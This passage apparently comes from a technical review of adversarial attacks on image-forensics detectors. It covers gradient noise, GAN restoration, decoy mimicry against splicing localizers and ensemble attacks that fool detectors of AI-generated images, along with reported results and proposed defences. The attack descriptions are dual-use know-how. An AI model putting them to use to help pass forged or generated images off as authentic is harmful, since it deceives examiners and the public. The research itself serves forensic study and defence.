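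Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by one grey level in the direction that increases the network's error. The resulting MSE of 1 (a PSNR of 48.1 dB) is several times that in the 2019 tests. They attacked each network in turn and ran all four detectors on the altered images. They never targeted the SVM, so the experiment measures how well attacks on networks transfer to SPAM features, but not how hard it is to attack those features directly.

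The table shows the share of patches that each detector still recognised as filtered with a 3 × 3 median filter. The last two rows are for a different attack.

| Attack | SPAM and SVM | Constrained network | Retrained SPAM network | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Noise aimed at the constrained network | 86.7% | 0% | 45.4% | 10.5% |
| Noise aimed at the retrained SPAM network | 92.3% | 99.95% | 6.4% | 35.2% |
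| Noise aimed at Xception | 99.8% | 43.9% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Restoration, original version | 19.3% | 49.2% | 15.7% | 91.7% |
| Restoration, stronger version | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 23.8% |

The second row of noise results is the most surprising. The retrained SPAM network and the SVM compute nearly the same statistics, yet noise that fooled the network on most patches fooled the SVM on fewer than 8%. An editor who builds a surrogate from a softened copy of the features could easily fail to fool the actual detector.

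SPAM features did not hold up this well for the other operations. Noise aimed at the constrained network cut the SVM's detection of blurring, resizing and JPEG compression to below 2%. Some of that drop may have come from simply adding noise, because random noise of about the same strength lowered the accuracy of Barni and colleagues' resizing detector to 0.74. Gragnaniello and colleagues report no test with random noise, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from aiming the noise at the network.

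The restoration attack uses a generative adversarial network, in which two networks are trained against each other. The generator is trained to turn a median-filtered picture back into a natural one, and the discriminator is trained to tell the generator's output from genuine pictures. Other terms in the training loss keep the output close to the original photograph. Gragnaniello and colleagues made the attack stronger by using a different discriminator.

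With a 7 × 7 median filter, the stronger version of the restoration attack reduced the SVM's detection rate to 3.7%, below that of all three networks (18.5% to 49.2%). Noise aimed at the networks had left the SVM's detection rate above 98%. Gragnaniello and colleagues suggest that such noise exploits weaknesses of one detector without restoring the statistics of a pristine image. Restoration does change those statistics, which makes a detector built on them the most vulnerable.

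This also suggests that noise exploiting a quirk in one network's decision boundary transfers to another detector only if that detector shares the quirk. A larger safety margin helps attacks transfer, as it did in the earlier tests on median-filter networks.

### Hiding one edit and inventing another

Noiseprint detects splicing with a mix of learned and hand-designed steps. A network extracts a noise residual that differs between camera models. Noiseprint then rounds and truncates the residual and counts how often each run of four values occurs, much as SPAM does. A clustering step separates pixels with different statistics, and the output is a map of scores that shows where someone may have pasted something in.

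*Adversarial mimicry attacks against image splicing forensics* (Boato, De Natale and colleagues, 2024) describes a mimicry attack that makes such a detector point to the wrong place. The attacker needs to know only the network that extracts the features, not the counting or the clustering. The attacker divides the forged image into patches and gives those that should look genuine a target representing pristine areas, and those in a decoy region a target representing forged areas. For Noiseprint, the pristine target is a residual of zero, and the forged target is the average residual of the truly forged patches multiplied by 5.

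The attack then minimises

½ ‖t(x) − F(x)‖²

for every patch x, where F(x) is the network's output and t(x) the target. It adds up the slopes of all patches and updates the whole image 50 times. Since F has exact slopes, the rounding and counting that come after it give the analyst no protection.

Boato and colleagues tested Noiseprint and EXIF-SC. EXIF-SC is a network trained to recognise whether two patches come from pictures with the same camera metadata. The decoys were objects covering about 2% of the image. The table gives the pixel-level area under the ROC curve for locating the true edit and the decoy.

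| Detector and image collection | True edit, before | True edit, after | Decoy, before | Decoy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseprint, DSO-1 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Noiseprint, Columbia | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| EXIF-SC, DSO-1 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| EXIF-SC, Columbia | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.98 |

With an area of 0.68, the map still contains a trace of the real edit. To recover it, the analyst would have to lower the threshold until the detector also flagged more than half of the untouched background. At the other thresholds Boato and colleagues tried, the map largely missed the true edit or hid it among false alarms. They add that someone who submitted many such pictures could discredit the detector altogether.

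The attack transferred poorly between detectors. Noise made for Noiseprint left EXIF-SC's area for the true edit on DSO-1 unchanged at 0.82, and noise made for EXIF-SC lowered Noiseprint's only from 0.91 to 0.82. An analyst who ran both detectors would have caught an attacker who prepared for only one. But applying the two attacks one after the other made both detectors flag the decoy, with areas of at least 0.92. The second attack sometimes undid part of the first. When the attack on EXIF-SC came last, Noiseprint's area for the true edit on DSO-1 recovered to 0.77.

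This weakens a proposal by Lorch and colleagues, who suggested requiring several networks of different designs to agree that an image is pristine, because attacks often fail to transfer between designs. The proposal may work against an attacker who knows only some of the networks, but an attacker who knows all of them can attack them all.

### Informed noise and plain recompression

In *Transferable Adversarial Attack on Image Tampering Localization*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2023) study how attacks transfer between localizers, programs that mark edited pixels. They aimed noise at one localizer, IF-OSN, whose designers had trained it to withstand the processing that social networks apply to pictures. They compared the result with simple laundering on 920 forged images, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pixels that belong to the edit with the share of the edit that the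 localizer flags. A perfect map scores 1.

| Localizer | No attack | JPEG, quality 55 | 3 × 3 median filter | Median filter, then JPEG | Noise aimed at IF-OSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-OSN | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| MVSS-Net | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| PSCC-Net | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| CAT-Net | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| TruFor | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
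| Average PSNR | | 30.4 dB | 26.9 dB | 26.1 dB | 35.5 dB |

Plain recompression harmed PSCC-Net and CAT-Net more than the transferred noise did. CAT-Net learns from the distribution of JPEG frequency coefficients, which recompression alters directly. The noise preserved the picture better, with less than a third of the squared error of recompression, and it was by far the most effective attack on IF-OSN itself. An editor who doesn't know the detector and accepts lower image quality might do as well by recompressing the image.

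Transfer also varied between image collections. On Columbia, the noise raised CAT-Net's score from 0.79 to 0.91, which would have helped the analyst. On DSO, it lowered the score from 0.33 to 0.04.

### Detectors of AI-generated images in 2025

*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of how attacks transfer between detectors of AI-generated images. All seven detectors in its main test learn their features, though one uses patches of only 9 × 9 pixels and so relies on fine local structure, as SPAM does. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector, changing each pixel by up to 16 grey levels, lowered the area under the curve to 0.05 or less for all seven.

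An area near 0 means the detector ranks generated images as more authentic than real ones. It can fall that low because Eddoubi and colleagues also altered the real images to make them look generated. A forger usually controls only the forgeries, so these figures overstate what that forger could achieve.

Noise designed to fool a single detector transferred mostly to detectors built on the same family of network. Three of the seven detectors extract features with CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and their captions. Noise aimed at one of these lowered the areas under the curve of the other two to 0.20 or less but left two conventional convolutional detectors at 0.93 or more. Noise aimed at either convolutional detector lowered the other to 0.06 or less and barely affected two of the CLIP detectors. An attacker with only one surrogate detector therefore has to guess the target's family.

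Attacking several detectors together removes much of this guesswork. Eddoubi and colleagues maximise the average error of M detectors,

(1/M) Σ Lₘ(x + δ)

where Lₘ is the error of detector m and δ is the noise, which must stay within the limit. When they left one detector out and attacked the other six, the area of the detector left out fell to between 0.02 and 0.36. The detector with 9 × 9 patches resisted best, losing about 55% of its area. Random noise within the same limits reduced the areas by only 10% to 16% on average, compared with 65% to 87% for the attack, so the damage came mostly from the direction of the changes.

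The same images also worked against five recent detectors that had not been used to make them. At 16 grey levels, the area of OmniAID fell from 0.78 to 0.15 and that of DDA from 0.93 to 0.34. The other three lost 20% to 25%. A commercial service rated a generated picture that had affected the stock market in 2023 as fake with 70% confidence. After Eddoubi and colleagues added noise aimed at a different detector, the service rated the picture real with 91% confidence.

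These changes are much larger than those needed to fool a known detector. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the altered images scored 0.85 at 8 grey levels and 0.63 at 16, and Eddoubi and colleagues do not describe the changes as invisible. They saved the altered images without lossy compression, so the tests don't show how well the attack survives compression by a messaging service.

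Detectors that rebuild an image with a generator's autoencoder seem to share weaknesses, even when their autoencoders come from different generators. Demchenko and colleagues attacked such detectors with the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. Noise made with any one of the three also worked against detectors that used the others, so an attacker who guesses the general method doesn't need to know which autoencoder the analyst chose.

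### Residuals inside current localizers, and defences for them

Some localizers still use residual statistics as one input among several. HDF-Net has one stream for colour and another based on the spatial rich model from steganalysis. MVSS-Net looks for noise that differs between parts of a picture. In *Active Adversarial Noise Suppression for Image Forgery Localization*, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2025) attacked both networks, along with IF-OSN and CoDE, a localizer trained by reinforcement learning, changing each pixel by at most 1 to 3 grey levels.

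On the Columbia images, projected gradient descent lowered CoDE's F1 score from 0.881 to 0.008 and HDF-Net's from 0.527 to 0.132. On each of the three collections for which Peng and colleagues list detailed results, HDF-Net kept between 24% and 31% of its score, while CoDE kept less than 4%. The rich-model stream may have helped HDF-Net, but the two networks differ in many other ways. Adding residual features clearly does not make a network secure, since a score of 0.132 is of little use to an examiner.

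Simple preprocessing (JPEG compression, resizing, added noise and median filtering) recovered almost none of the performance lost to the fast gradient sign method, and only part of that lost to a slower attack that searches for the smallest change.

Peng and colleagues then trained a small network to correct each picture before the localizer processes it. The first stage of training brings the localizer's internal features for an attacked image close to those for the unattacked forgery, and the second does the same for the final map. They trained only on images attacked with the fast gradient sign method, but the correction also worked against five other attacks, typically restoring 90% or more of the original score. When the correction was applied to unattacked forgeries, the localizers kept 94% to 99% of their scores on average.

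Peng and colleagues, however, made the attacks against the localizer alone, not the localizer and the correction together. They call this a white-box test, but an attacker with perfect knowledge would include both. After correction, several localizers scored higher on attacked images than on the original forgeries, for instance 0.783 against 0.723 for CoDE on one collection. These gains deserve caution because the fast gradient sign method uses the true map of the edit to calculate its noise. The noise may therefore contain information about where the edit is, which the correction may have learned to exploit but a real attacker need not leave.

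*ForensicsSAM* (2025) describes a localizer that activates extra components only when a separate detector finds attack noise. Across four attacks, each at two strengths, the localizer's F1 score dropped by 0.095 to 0.123, compared with 0.378 to 0.400 for AutoSAM, another localizer. Training had included only one of the attacks. The noise detector could be useful even when the localizer fails, since a photograph containing such noise is suspicious in itself. But the detector is also a classifier, so an attacker who obtains it can optimize the noise to lower its score as well, as Fan and colleagues' attacker did with six recapture detectors at once.
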